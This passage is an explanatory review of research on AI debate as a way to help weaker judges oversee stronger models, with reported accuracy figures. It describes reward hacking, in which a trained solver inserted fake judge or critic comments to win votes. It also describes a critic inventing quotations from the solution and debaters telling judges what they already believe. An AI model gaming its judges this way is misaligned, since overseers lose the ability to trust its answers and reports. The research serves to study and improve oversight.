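When they weren't assigned a belief, most of the larger models usually answered correctly before the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Small models did worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first but only 42.4% when it came second.

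Discussion among AI judges often amounted to giving in to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed after a debate, the judge in the minority changed its verdict in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring the three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Juries of seven were no more accurate than juries of three.

Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results with GPT-4o as the judge. It judged 69.8% of COVID-19 debates correctly, about the same share as people did. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their human judges and shared this information with the debaters. But some of its answers may have come from its training data. In the study of little-known science, giving models a false belief made them much less accurate, so assigned personas are not a reliable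 way to improve judges.

A judge's general ability matters too. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable AI judges picked the right side more often, but making the debaters more capable left the results about the same, as one would expect when two equal opponents improve together. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped with three of five pairs of models. With those three, a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above a minimum level of ability.

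### Debaters who argue for what they believe

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, whereas the original proposal let debaters choose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for positions they hold. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeating each question in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker AI judge.

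Models won more often when they defended the view they had given earlier. This somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, if a model's consistent answers count as its beliefs. But the questions had no agreed answer, so the winning side was not necessarily right. The judge was also a language model and may have shared the debaters' views.

Two other results are less reassuring. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. And when the researchers described the judge as disagreeing with a model and let the model choose a side, it tended to choose the judge's. A debater trained to win could likewise learn to tell judges what they already believe.

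The second debater won more often when it could read the first one's latest argument before replying. Many experiments therefore have both sides write at the same time, as in the study of little-known science.

### Debate as a training reward

The debaters in the experiments above were not trained to win. Training is a harder test of whether debate helps judges, because it rewards whatever convinces the judge, including tricks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain from training, using questions about a hidden text. Two projects in 2026 trained models to debate mathematics problems before weaker AI judges, with different results.

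In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve problems as "Alice" and criticise the solutions as "Bob". A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

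When Alice trained without a critic, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments to her solutions written as if by the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all of her solutions contained them. With Bob in the game, she did not develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

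(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Keeping accuracy from falling is probably the greater benefit, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The other project, *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), found that solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers suggest that their own problems were harder for the model at the start, so both sides had more mathematics to learn.

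Their critic, Bob, also learned to mislead the judge when the judge was weak enough. When they stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the stronger judge's level.

This may explain why researchers disagree about the value of extra rounds. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters to win, found that replies added nothing after the critic's first statement. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, selected the answers that a judge liked best, which also rewards tricks. They found that longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. Replies may therefore matter mainly when a debater has learned to trick the judge.

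The success of the DeepMind experiment also depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. The persuasion experiments suggested that people, too, are swayed by the number of claims an AI makes. An equal word limit for both sides would remove that advantage, but a short limit also makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle mistake.
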